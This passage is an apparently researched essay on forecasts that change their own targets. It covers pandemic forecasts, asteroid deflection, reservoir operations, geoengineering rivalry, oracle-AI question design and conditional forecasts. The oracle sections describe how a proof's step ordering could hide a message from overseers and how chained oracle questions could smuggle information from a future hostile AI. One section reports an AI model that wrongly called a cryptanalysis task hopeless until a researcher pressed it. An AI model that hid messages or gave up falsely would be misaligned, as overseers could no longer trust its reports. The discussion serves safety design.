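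The combined forecast predicted deaths far better than the naive rule at both horizons, but it predicted cases worse at two weeks, largely because most models projected that October's rise would continue into November. Germany had meanwhile introduced a partial lockdown and changed its testing rules, and Bracher and colleagues presume that the two together flattened the curve. Twelve days was therefore sometimes long enough for policy to affect the count.

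Even so, a policy that makes a forecast wrong may not be a reaction to it. German legislators tied restrictions mainly to the number of cases already reported over the previous seven days. If they would have imposed the same lockdown after any forecast, the case numbers were isolated from the forecasts but hard to predict, like the river whose dam keepers trust their own gauges. The study doesn't show whether this was the case, because nobody issued different forecasts to see whether officials would act differently.

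In a follow-up, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022) covered January to April 2021, when restrictions were steadier. They pooled this period with the earlier one and checked forecast ranges that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time. Four weeks ahead, the ranges for cases contained it only 13 times out of 19 in Germany and 10 out of 19 in Poland. The ranges for deaths were about as reliable as intended.

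Two Polish teams forecast cases in Poland better than the other teams did in March 2021. Most models predicted that cases would keep rising, but these teams expected the government to tighten restrictions. It did so on 27 March, and cases peaked in the week ending 3 April. A week is very little time for restrictions to affect case counts, the teams had also allowed for the season, and the Easter holiday made the figures less reliable, so their success may have been partly luck. Still, it suggests that forecasting cases more than two weeks ahead requires predicting government policy as well as the spread of the virus.

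### Pushing an asteroid early

With asteroids the difficulty is the other way round, because astronomers can often predict an orbit decades ahead and a small push has time to grow. Suppose a spacecraft increases the speed v of an asteroid on a nearly circular orbit by a small amount Δv. The asteroid moves to a slightly larger orbit, whose size exceeds the old one by a fraction 2Δv/v. By Kepler's third law, the time for one orbit grows as the size to the power 3/2, so it increases by a fraction 3Δv/v. After a time t the asteroid is running late by t × 3Δv/v. Multiplying by its speed gives the distance by which it has fallen behind:

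displacement ≈ 3 × Δv × t.

An asteroid heading for the Earth's centre must fall behind by about one Earth radius, or 6,371 kilometres, to miss the Earth. The factor of three builds up only over an orbit or more, so the first row of the table is just the distance divided by the time.

| Warning | Change in speed needed |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.8 km/s |
| 1 year | 6.7 cm/s |
| 10 years | 6.7 mm/s |
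| 100 years | 0.67 mm/s |

These figures are approximate because they ignore the Earth's gravity and the shape of the particular orbit. The B612 Foundation's *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* reports the same pattern in simulations of many orbits. Most of the asteroids needed only a small push, and as little as ten years' warning could be enough.

NASA tested such a push in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft, weighing about 580 kilograms, crashed into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid. The collision changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second and shortened its 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. Debris thrown from the crater made the push more than three times as strong as the spacecraft's momentum alone would have. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth, but the same change in speed would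 put a similar body on a collision course one Earth radius behind its predicted position in about 25 years. DART cost roughly $325 million. People who receive a forecast of an impact by an asteroid of this size decades ahead now know that they can respond and roughly what it would cost.

On 27 December 2024, two years after DART, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that might hit the Earth in December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records how the odds of impact changed, though nobody had touched the asteroid. They reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025, fell to 1.5 per cent the next day and 0.28 per cent the day after, and soon stood at 0.004 per cent.

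The rise and the fall had the same cause, which was that astronomers were narrowing down the asteroid's path. On the line along which its possible positions lay, the Earth took up about 16,400 kilometres. If the possible positions had been spread evenly over 1.6 million kilometres, the chance of a hit would have been 1 per cent. If new observations had narrowed them to 530,000 kilometres, with the Earth still among them, the chance would have risen to 3 per cent. Once the range no longer included the Earth, the chance would have been zero. (The real calculation does not spread the positions evenly, but it works in much the same way.)

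The forecast did change what people did. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle et al., 2026) describes how an international warning network coordinated observations by some of the world's largest telescopes as the asteroid faded from view. These observations changed the next forecast but did not affect the asteroid.

In May 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon. Debris from the impact might have endangered satellites and astronauts. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) calculated the change in the asteroid's velocity needed to prevent the impact. In the worst case, a change of 0.22 centimetres per second would be enough in November 2028, but 1,400 times as much, 310 centimetres per second, would be needed about 50 days before the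 impact.

A late push would also have risked breaking the asteroid into pieces on unpredictable paths. As a rough rule, planners keep the change in speed below a tenth of the speed at which loose rock would escape the asteroid's gravity. For 2024 YR4 that limit was probably about 0.3 centimetres per second, and in the worst case the change needed would have exceeded it from March 2029. Barbee and colleagues concluded that deflection was impractical, though spacecraft launched between 2029 and 2032 could have blown the asteroid into small, widely scattered fragments.

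In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found asteroid 2024 YR4 again. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) put its closest approach at 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. The possible lunar impact had been reflexive, because a confident forecast of one might well have led somebody to launch a mission to prevent it. No such forecast was made, so the asteroid kept to its path.

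### Dams that follow the forecast

In northern California, by contrast, forecasts of rain and runoff now routinely alter river levels. Coyote Valley Dam, completed in 1959, holds back Lake Mendocino on the Russian River system. For decades its manual required operators to release water after a storm to make room for the next one, whether or not another was coming, according to a US Army Corps of Engineers official in Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). The operators had access to good forecasts and could change the river within hours, but the manual isolated the river from those forecasts by requiring the same releases whether the forecast was wet or dry.

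Forecast-informed reservoir operations let operators keep water when no large storm is on the way and release it before one arrives. Researchers first simulated the scheme using forecasts for past storms. The Corps then approved departures from the manual for the 2019 and 2020 water years, which run from October to September. Water year 2019 was fairly wet, and 2020 was the third driest in 127 years.

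The researchers measured the effect by comparing the water actually in the lake with the amount a model gave for the old rules. In 2020 the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres) more than the model gave, a gain of 19 per cent. The Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee's *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (2021) then compared four versions of the scheme with the old operations on 16 measures. All four would have carried more water into the dry season and let the operators lower the lake before a major storm.

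The trial had no identical lake to serve as a control. But the old manual left operators little choice, so a model can estimate what they would have done more reliably than it could for most human decisions. The evidence on floods is weaker. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* reports that the trials, which continued until 2025, did not increase flooding downstream, but seven winters contain few extreme storms, and Sonoma Water benefits from the stored water.

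The US Army Corps of Engineers made the practice permanent in October 2025. Its *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) lets operators use five-day streamflow forecasts to decide whether to keep up to 11,650 acre-feet in space that the old rules left empty for floods. Releasing all of that water over five days would add about 33 cubic metres per second to the river below the dam. Different forecasts can therefore lead to quite different flows, but the manual limits the difference.

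These forecasts don't affect the rain or the water flowing into the lake, which arrives from upstream whatever the operators do. They do now affect the lake's level and the flow below the dam, because they guide releases. Sonoma Water takes the National Weather Service's streamflow predictions, works out what they imply for the lake and the lower river, and recommends releases to the Corps at least once a day in winter and spring. Elsewhere in the state, planners want forecasts to reduce floods as well as save water. Maven's Notebook's *New report shows implementation of forecast informed reservoir operations at Lake Oroville* (2025) describes the first assessment with flood reduction as its main goal.

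### How skill buys time and cheaper actions

Critics of the reply from cost and lead time can object that lead time depends on the predictor's skill, since a better predictor can warn people earlier and give them longer to act. The history of Lake Mendocino supports this objection. The dam had stood for 60 years before operators began using forecasts to guide its gates, and they did so after scientists had improved their predictions of atmospheric rivers, which cause most of the area's floods. The steering committee has sketched a second stage, in which operators would use forecasts to manage more of the reservoir if measurements show further gains in forecast skill.

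Longer warning also makes gentler methods possible. *Painting Asteroids for Planetary Defense* (2021) calculates that changing the surface of a 50-metre asteroid could shift it by about 1,000 kilometres in 30 years or 3,000 in a century. The larger shift is almost half the Earth's radius, enough to make an asteroid miss if it would otherwise have struck well off centre.

A very late forecast is still not reflexive. If a perfect predictor announced an asteroid impact one hour ahead, the announcement would not change the asteroid's path. But people who trusted the predictor would have asked it years earlier, and the outcome would have depended on that earlier answer. A short lead time therefore isolates the target only from the last forecast in a series.

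A predictor can also reveal the cheapest action that works. The push of 0.22 centimetres per second for 2024 YR4 was only about a third of what the rule for circular orbits gives, because the asteroid would have been at its closest point to the Sun, where a push along its long, narrow orbit has the most effect. The asteroid Apophis offered a far bigger saving. It will pass close to the Earth in 2029, and astronomers once feared that this encounter might put it on course for a later collision. *Threat Mitigation* puts the push needed after the 2029 encounter at about 5 centimetres per second, but at as little as half a thousandth of a millimetre per second before 2020. The Earth's gravity would have magnified the early push 100,000 times. (Astronomers have since ruled out an impact by Apophis for at least a century.)

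Skill also has the opposite effect, because it prevents unnecessary action. If astronomers had not found 2024 YR4 with the Webb telescope, they would have had to wait until about June 2028 to see it again, only five months before the best moment to push it. To be ready for that moment, governments would have had to start building spacecraft while the chance of a lunar impact was still about 4 per cent. A predictor that raises fewer false alarms will disturb fewer targets in practice, even though each target would still respond to a false alarm.

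The critics are right about targets that are isolated only because people find out too late or don't know how to influence them. A good enough predictor will eventually make such targets reflexive.

### Costs that knowledge does not remove

Some work would remain even if everyone knew exactly what was coming and what to do about it. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs, weighs over a trillion tonnes. Making it miss the Earth would take roughly 800,000 pushes as strong as DART's with ten years' warning, and about 80,000 with a century's warning. Nuclear explosions would give a stronger push per launch. A close pass like that of Apophis could greatly reduce the number of pushes needed, but a predictor can only find such a pass if the asteroid's orbit contains one.

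Building a spacecraft also takes time. NASA's asteroid centre ran a planning exercise about an invented asteroid due to hit within months, and told participants that in reality no spacecraft could launch on such short notice (CNEOS, 2021). In such cases people can only adapt. The US National Academies recommend warning, shelter and evacuation when time is very short, and reserve hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft mostly for threats that are years or decades away. Better knowledge would speed up a rocket's design more than its manufacture.

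Laws and public opposition can hold people back even when they have the means to act. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier exercise in which spacecraft accidentally broke up an imaginary asteroid, and nobody sent nuclear devices because a controversy about using them was not resolved in time. Exercises are scripted, so this shows only that planners find such a delay believable. Lake Mendocino provides a real example. Talbot and Yeates (2026) quote the Corps' 2016 regulation, under which operators may use forecasts in planning but must base releases on observed conditions "to the extent practicable". Changing the lake's own manual took until 2025, but better forecasts did lead to the change. Law slows the effect of predictive skill without stopping it, unless lawmakers want the target left alone for some other reason.

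Rivals who want opposite outcomes look like a more lasting obstacle. The planet's temperature is the clearest case, since many governments could afford to cool it by reflecting sunlight, and they may disagree about how much cooling they want. Without opposition, the government that wanted the most cooling could impose it on everyone. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, examine how others might resist by releasing something that warms the planet or by neutralising the reflecting particles. The prospect of such resistance might deter a government from acting alone, or it might make relations between states more dangerous.

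*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) analyses the contest as a game with three possible results: a clash in which each side escalates its intervention against the other's, a treaty under which both abstain, and cooperation on an agreed amount of cooling. The result depends on how far apart the countries' preferred temperatures are. According to an LSE summary, countries in a clash waste large resources on cancelling out each other's interventions.

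A clash between rivals need not isolate the temperature from the predictor, as a simpler game shows. Country A wants the world 1 °C cooler than it is, and country B wants no change. Each tries to minimise the squared gap between the actual temperature and its preferred one, plus the square of its own intervention in degrees. In equilibrium, A cools the world by two-thirds of a degree and B warms it by one-third, for a net cooling of one-third. A trusted forecaster then announces that natural causes are about to add half a degree of warming. A increases its cooling to five-sixths of a degree, and B, which also dislikes the extra warmth, cuts its own warming to one-sixth, so the net cooling doubles to two-thirds of a degree.

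A and B work against each other because they want different temperatures, but the forecast moves them both in the same direction, so the temperature is still strongly reflexive. If interventions cost a tenth as much, A cools by 5.2 degrees and B warms by 4.8 before any announcement, so far more is wasted, and the forecast has even more influence. Rivalry isolates a target only if the rivals' reactions to the forecast are opposite and about equal, or if the rivalry stops everyone from acting.

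A treaty to abstain from solar geoengineering would do the second. Negotiating it would not be easy, and the Planetary Security Initiative (2026) summarises critics who warn that treating the technology as a field of strategic competition could make international cooperation harder. While the treaty held, a forecast of extra warming would not lead anyone to dim the sun, so next year's temperature would stay isolated even though the technology is cheap. The treaty would hold only as long as governments feared a clash more than the weather, and a trusted forecast of a deadly heatwave could change that.

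## Replies from restricting the questions

A treaty isolates the planet's temperature only while governments comply with it, and budgets and deadlines can also change. A more cautious reply to the general argument is to accept that many targets will become reflexive and ask a powerful predictor only about those that will not.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be useful to ask an oracle and would not add to the risk. It covered two kinds of oracle. One earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The other must choose its answer from a short list, which limits what it can tell its readers. Neither design requires isolated targets, but several entries used them.

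### Settled facts

Causes come before their effects, so no forecast can change whether a patient caught measles as a child or how much gold a ship was carrying when it sank. Doctors, detectives and historians ask many questions like these. One contest entry suggested having the oracle guess forgotten Bitcoin wallet passwords, with the owners paying a share of the money they recovered. Each password already exists, and a computer could try the guesses without anyone reading them.

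The evidence for a fact is easier to change than the fact itself. Suppose a predictor gives a 90 per cent chance that the old ledgers in a company's basement show fraud, and a guilty manager shreds them that night. The fraud still happened, but the prediction affected whether investigators would find proof of it. Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) reports that Wei Dai won a share of a prize for another entry, which asked the oracle where on Earth to look for evidence of the most serious crime that someone was committing or planning. Much of that evidence would exist before the oracle answered, but the police would have to reach it before the criminals heard the answer.

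Some questions about the past depend on measurements nobody has made yet. Suppose 10,000 people caught flu last week. If a fifth of them get tested this week, the official count will be 2,000, but if an alarming estimate leads two-fifths to get tested, the count will be 4,000. The forecaster is therefore scored on a reflexive count, even though the number of infections is isolated.

A fact is settled only if everything that determines it has already happened, and a question's past tense doesn't guarantee this. The question "In which town was the next prime minister born?" is about a birth that took place decades ago, but its answer depends on an election that a forecast might influence.

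### Mathematical truths

People can't change whether a particular number is prime, whatever anyone announces and however much time and money they have. A predictor can also supply proofs for many of its answers, which a simple program can check, so users don't have to trust the predictor.

A prediction can still affect when a proof appears, because that depends on what mathematicians do. Suppose each team working on a problem has an independent 5 per cent chance of solving it within a year. With two teams, the chance of a solution is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. If a trusted predictor announces that a proof is close and 18 more teams join, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A forecast that the problem is hopeless could lead both original teams to give up.

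An AI system's pessimism about its own chances nearly ended a search that later succeeded. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The language model Claude Mythos Preview at first reported that there was nothing easy to find and that a different result would require a different target. A researcher replied that models tend to think the task impossible and so don't try. The researcher kept pressing, and the model found a new idea about three days after turning to a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds. The idea led to an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, though still far from practical. If the researcher had accepted the early reports, the search would have ended and the reports would have looked correct.

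A mathematical question can also contain a forecast. Whether a certain program will print a number above 100 is a mathematical question, but if the program simulates the stock market from today's data, traders will treat the answer as a forecast of prices. Their trades will then move real prices away from the simulated ones, while the answer about the program stays correct.

A correct proof in a formal language can still contain a hidden message. One contestant assumed otherwise, and Armstrong replied that he could easily write such a proof by adding unnecessary steps. A proof without unnecessary steps can also hide a short message in the order of its steps. If it has 100 places where either of two steps could come first, those choices can encode 100 bits, enough for about a dozen letters.

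In his unfinished dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky imagines closing this channel. Alice proposes an AI that proves only theorems people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof and outputs a single 0 or 1, after which thermite destroys it. Her critic, Bob, agrees that this might work but calls it useless. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He says the hard part in his own field is thinking up the theorems, and that proving them faster would have put the field ahead by perhaps a month.

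Bob judges the machine by whether it could protect humanity from hostile AI, a standard few inventions would meet. A reliable yes or no would still be very useful to people who want to know whether a cipher has a certain weakness or whether an aircraft's software can ever crash. But they would need to know what to ask, and an AI that suggested the theorems would have much more opportunity to influence them.

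### Events beyond anyone's reach

The rule for deflecting asteroids can also be used to estimate how hard it would be to change the time of an eclipse. The Moon moves at about a kilometre per second, so delaying an eclipse by a minute means setting the Moon back by about 60 kilometres. With 50 years' notice, this requires a change in speed of only 0.013 millimetres per second, but the Moon is so heavy that it would take about 80 billion pushes as strong as DART's. The times of eclipses within a human lifetime are therefore isolated from anything people are likely to be able to do for a long while. A parliament could change the clock time of an eclipse by an hour by abolishing summer time, but it is unlikely to do so because of a forecast.

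Electricity companies use eclipse times to plan for the loss of solar power, but astronomers already predict eclipses so well that a more powerful predictor would add little. It could help more with solar storms, in which clouds of charged gas from the Sun usually reach the Earth within a few days. A solar storm in 1989 cut off power to millions of people in Quebec for about nine hours. The strength of a storm is isolated from the forecast because nobody can turn the gas aside, but a blackout is not isolated, because grid operators who expect the storm can protect their equipment.

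If present physics is right, no engineering can overcome the limit set by the speed of light. A forecast published today cannot affect a star d light years away for d years, and astronomers on Earth could not see any effect for another d years. The light they receive from the star is therefore isolated from today's forecast for 2d years, and during that time someone who wants to change the answer can interfere only with the telescopes. This period is about eight and a half years for Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, and over a thousand years for Betelgeuse, a giant star that will one day explode.

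On Earth, the speed of light provides almost no isolation. Light could travel from Chicago to New York in about four thousandths of a second, so a forecast made in Chicago is unable to affect a share price in New York for only that long.

### Conditional forecasts

People mostly want forecasts of things they might change. Conditional forecasts, one for each possible action, can sometimes meet this need while the quantities they predict stay isolated. In Boeken and colleagues' epidemic example, the officials' reaction to any single probability of an outbreak makes that probability wrong. If the officials instead receive one forecast with social distancing and one without, they choose the action with the lower chance of an outbreak, and their choice doesn't make either forecast wrong.

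| What the forecaster announces | What officials do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A single probability above 50% | Order distancing | No outbreak, so the forecast is wrong |
| A single probability of 50% or less | Nothing | An outbreak, so the forecast is wrong |
| 100% without distancing, 0% with it | Order distancing | No outbreak, as forecast for distancing |

The other half of the pair is also correct, since the outbreak would have come without distancing. Both halves stay correct because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the officials' decision. In symbols, with A for the action and Y for the outcome,

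P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

To find out whether a condition has this effect, one can draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Here one arrow runs from the forecast to distancing and another from distancing to the outbreak. Holding distancing fixed blocks the only path between forecast and outbreak. A common cause can also link two things, as air pressure links the barometer to the storm, and holding that cause fixed blocks the path. A common effect, by contrast, links its causes only when someone holds it fixed. A condition that leaves no open path between forecast and outcome "d-separates" them, where the d stands for "directional".

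Theorem 1 in Boeken and colleagues' paper says what a forecaster can conclude if she knows the diagram but not how strong the effects are or what form they take. The following statements are equivalent:

1. The condition d-separates the forecast from the outcome.
2. In every world that fits the diagram, the forecast makes no difference to the outcome once the condition is given.
3. Every such world has a conditional forecast that is correct for all actions.
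4. Every such world has a conditional forecast that is correct at least for the actions that might follow it.

If the forecast makes no difference once the action is given, each action has one true probability, and the forecaster can announce it. The converse also holds. If the forecast can affect the outcome by a path that bypasses the action, there are cases where every conditional forecast is wrong for at least one action that people might take. For example, suppose people might take any of the actions, and the true probability depends on the forecast. If the forecast gives 70 per cent for at least one action, the true probability becomes 20 per cent for all of them. Otherwise it becomes 70 per cent for all of them.

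The theorem is about what a diagram can guarantee. Even if a path avoids the condition, a correct forecast may still exist in a particular world. Similarly, the newspaper had three correct forecasts of a bank run without using any condition.

### Emissions scenarios and missing routes

Boeken and colleagues' practical example is the climate projections published in 2021 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body. The panel estimated warming separately for five paths of future emissions. The temperatures below are averages for 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900.

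| Carbon dioxide emissions | Best estimate of warming | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Fall to net zero around 2050 | 1.4 °C | 1.0–1.8 °C |
| Fall to net zero later in the century | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.4 °C |
| Stay near current levels until mid-century | 2.7 °C | 2.1–3.5 °C |
| Roughly double by 2100 | 3.6 °C | 2.8–4.6 °C |
| Roughly double by 2050 | 4.4 °C | 3.3–5.7 °C |

If governments read the bottom row and cut their emissions, they move the world to a higher row without making any of the rows wrong. The same cuts could make a single forecast of 2.7 °C wrong. But a city can't decide how high to build its sea wall from the table alone, because it also needs probabilities for the emissions paths, and those are reflexive.

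The condition must also cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. Governments frightened by the bottom row might dim the sun instead of cutting emissions, and the world would then be cooler than forecast for those emissions. Adding "and nobody dims the sun" to the condition fixes this, but each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forecasts, so ten conditions require 1,024 forecasts. In the epidemic, a forecast might affect the outcome without any decision by officials, by persuading people to stay at home before they are ordered to.

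A subtler problem is that a hidden common cause can make the chance of an outbreak given distancing depend on the forecast, even if the forecast affects only whether officials order distancing. Suppose hospitals send officials a confidential report, which is alarming half the time. With distancing, the chance of an outbreak is 40 per cent if the report is alarming and 10 per cent if it isn't. Officials order distancing if either the public forecast or the report is alarming. After an alarming forecast, they always order it, so the chance of an outbreak given distancing is 25 per cent. After a reassuring forecast, they order it only if the report is alarming, so the chance given distancing is 40 per cent.

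Including the report in the condition would solve this if the forecaster knew the report existed. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

Nobody can check the forecast for an action that people decide against, so a forecaster can lie about it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm. In an advertising version of it, a company will run whichever of two campaigns has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50 per cent for television and 25 per cent for newspapers, and the forecaster pays a fine equal to the square of her error.

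If she is honest, the company chooses television and her expected fine is 0.25. If she says 20 per cent for television and 25 per cent for newspapers, the company chooses newspapers. Her expected fine is then

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19.

She does better by lying, and the company never learns that it rejected the better campaign. Her forecast for newspapers was correct, so her record is excellent.

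One remedy, which Boeken and colleagues credit to Chen and others, is to choose at random occasionally. The company might run the campaign with the lower forecast one time in a hundred, and divide each fine by the probability of the choice that led to it. Fines from those rare runs then count a hundred times as much, so the expected fine is the sum of the fines for the two campaigns. That sum is 0.44 for the honest forecaster and 0.53 for the liar. The method suits advertising but not epidemics, because no government would cancel social distancing at random one time in a hundred.

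Physical science offers a partial substitute, because the same equations produce every row of the climate table. Researchers can rerun an old climate model with the emissions that actually occurred and compare the result with measured temperatures. A good match gives some support to the other rows, though less to those furthest from observed conditions.

### An isolated answer that ended a signature scheme

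A question can have a perfectly isolated target even if its answer has large effects. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message comes from the holder of a secret key, and was designed to resist quantum computers. On 14 May, the American standards agency NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK was among the schemes that had survived an 18-month evaluation. Adoption as a NIST standard would have put HAWK into wide use.

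HAWK's security depended on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that the scheme disguised a highly structured lattice by transforming it. To find the secret key, an attacker had to work out how the disguised lattice matched the original. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of symmetry would make this much easier, but they didn't know of one that an attacker could use.

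Claude Mythos Preview found one. This took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in lattices. For HAWK-256, a small version intended as a target for attackers, the expected work of an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack but were much weaker than their designers had thought.

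Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), they had confirmed the attack and concluded that simple repairs, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, would make it uncompetitive.

The symmetry was already there when the designers submitted HAWK, and no announcement could have created or removed it. The answer still ended the scheme's candidacy eleven weeks after NIST had advanced it. The effect was good in this case, because such reviews are meant to find flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. If banks had already been using a scheme whose keys were as easy to recover as those of HAWK-256, the same kind of answer, about an equally isolated target, would have let thieves forge signatures.

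Keeping the answer secret might not have helped for long. Van Gent thinks he and Pulles were only a modest step from finding it, and Leiden University reports that a human reached similar results later that week. But even a short delay can matter if it gives users time to replace a broken scheme.

### Who decides that a question is safe

Someone must decide which questions belong on the safe list. The person asking is a poor judge, because she wants the answer and may not notice that a question about a birth is really about an election. A predictor may have far more information about the possible effects, but if it chooses the questions, users depend on how it evaluates its own answers.

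Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail of this second sort, but it tests for harm, not reflexive targets. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the chance of specified harms with and without the answer. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by more than a threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 1 in 1,000 with it. The odds rise about tenfold, a difference of 2.3 in natural logarithms, so a threshold of 0.7, which allows the odds to double, would block the answer. Such a guardrail could block a dangerous answer about a cipher, which a test for isolation would let through.

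The two estimates are themselves a conditional forecast, so they are hard to check. When the system withholds an answer, nobody learns whether releasing it would have done harm. A guardrail could therefore be far too strict without anyone noticing, and people might discover that it was too lax only through an accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that their training method makes such predictors very unlikely. That conclusion depends on assumptions about training, which outside certifiers would have to check.

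Certifiers would also have to take questions off the list as people's abilities grew.

| Question | What would take it off the list |
|---|---|
| Is this 300-digit number prime? | Nothing |
| Did this patient catch measles in 1990? | Nothing, unless her medical records settle the answer |
| Will Betelgeuse be seen to explode before 2100? | Nothing, apart from tampering with telescopes |
| When will the solar eclipse of September 2081 begin? | The power to push the Moon |
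| Will this hurricane reach Miami in a week? | A working way to steer storms |
| How high will the river below this dam rise? | Operators who follow the forecast, as some already do |

Certifiers should judge a question by what its readers could do with the predictor's help, including its answers to other questions, because the predictor may show people how to alter a target. Waiting until people can already do so would be a mistake. Certifiers may also have little time. Anthropic says that in one year language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date, as well as a stated audience and lead time.

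Checking questions one at a time can miss dangers that arise from several together. Armstrong gave $150 to a contestant called cousin_it for pointing out one such danger, a "bucket chain". Suppose people ask an oracle to predict the message they would send back to themselves in a week if nobody read its answer. That message may draw on an oracle's prediction of the following week's message, and so on. Although each question covers only a week, information can then pass back from years ahead, perhaps from a future in which a hostile AI writes the messages. Answers to unconnected questions can also be dangerous in combination. For example, the properties of a thousand chemicals may be harmless individually but together amount to instructions for making a poison.

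### The questions that people would lose

Armstrong accepted that making his oracles safe meant users could not ask whatever they liked or hold long conversations to clarify an answer. His example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The short-list oracle names a project, the funders pick another at random, and after a year they reward the oracle if its project did better. Naming one project in a million conveys only about 20 bits, which leaves little room for a hidden message. But the answer still has a large influence on what happens, because it decides who gets the money.

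A strict rule of isolated targets would exclude this question and most questions about elections, prices and wars. One contestant proposed asking for forecasts on all Metaculus questions due to close by a certain date, and scoring them only if nobody saw the answers. Heitzig objects to such questions because someone who has read the answer no longer lives in the world it describes.

Conditional forecasts recover some of what the rule excludes, particularly where a few identifiable people make the decision and everyone can see what they chose. The rule also still allows questions about mathematics, diagnosis and much of natural science, which would provide far more than the single bit about a theorem that Alice's machine would give. The greater loss is advice about plans. William_S, whose entry shared the short-list prize with Wei Dai's, proposed asking the oracle to choose the most promising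 line of criticism of a plan for building safe AI. People would spend time on that criticism and on another picked at random, then judge which had been more useful. Their verdict would depend on how they used the time, and perhaps on knowing which criticism the oracle had picked, so the rule would forbid the question even though the answer might save them from a fatal mistake.

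## What happens to accuracy when a forecast can move its target

People who still ask about quantities that a forecast can change need to know how far they can trust the answers. Even when a correct forecast exists, a false one may score better.

### A pencil, a square and a diagonal

A forecast that changes its outcome can still be accurate if the forecaster knows how people will react and allows for it, as the navigation app did when it predicted 400 cars and 400 came. Morgenstern's reason for doubting economic forecasts in 1928 didn't account for this. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, he reasoned that a forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong.

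In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Simon, writing about election polls, showed that at least one published forecast will match the outcome that follows if the reaction function has no jumps and the outcome stays within fixed limits. For a single number, a drawing can prove this. The drawing is a square whose horizontal axis shows the published forecast, from 0 to 100 per cent, and whose vertical axis shows the outcome that follows. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where the two are equal.

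The graph of any continuous reaction function is an unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge that never leaves the square. The line must start on or above the diagonal, which begins in the bottom left corner, and end on or below it, because the diagonal ends in the top right corner. The line must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent. The original proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

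A correct forecast is of little use if nobody can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her, just as the river's forecaster had to know k. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy under uncertainty and found that even if it is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

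Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging about some targets. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Everyone revises their expectations after a mistake. If there are enough hermits, the group settles at a stable level whether or not anyone forecasts it, so a forecaster who can calculate that level can announce it without knowing how many people will believe her. With a group of trackers, the forecaster's difficulty is whether they fully believe her. If they do, her public forecast can come true even if she could not have predicted privately what they would do.

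### Being right on average

A forecaster who sees many similar cases can also learn from her mistakes. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Juan Carlos Perdomo proves that forecasts can always match the frequencies that follow. His proof gives her an efficient way to find such forecasts, even if the reaction function is discontinuous and she doesn't know it.

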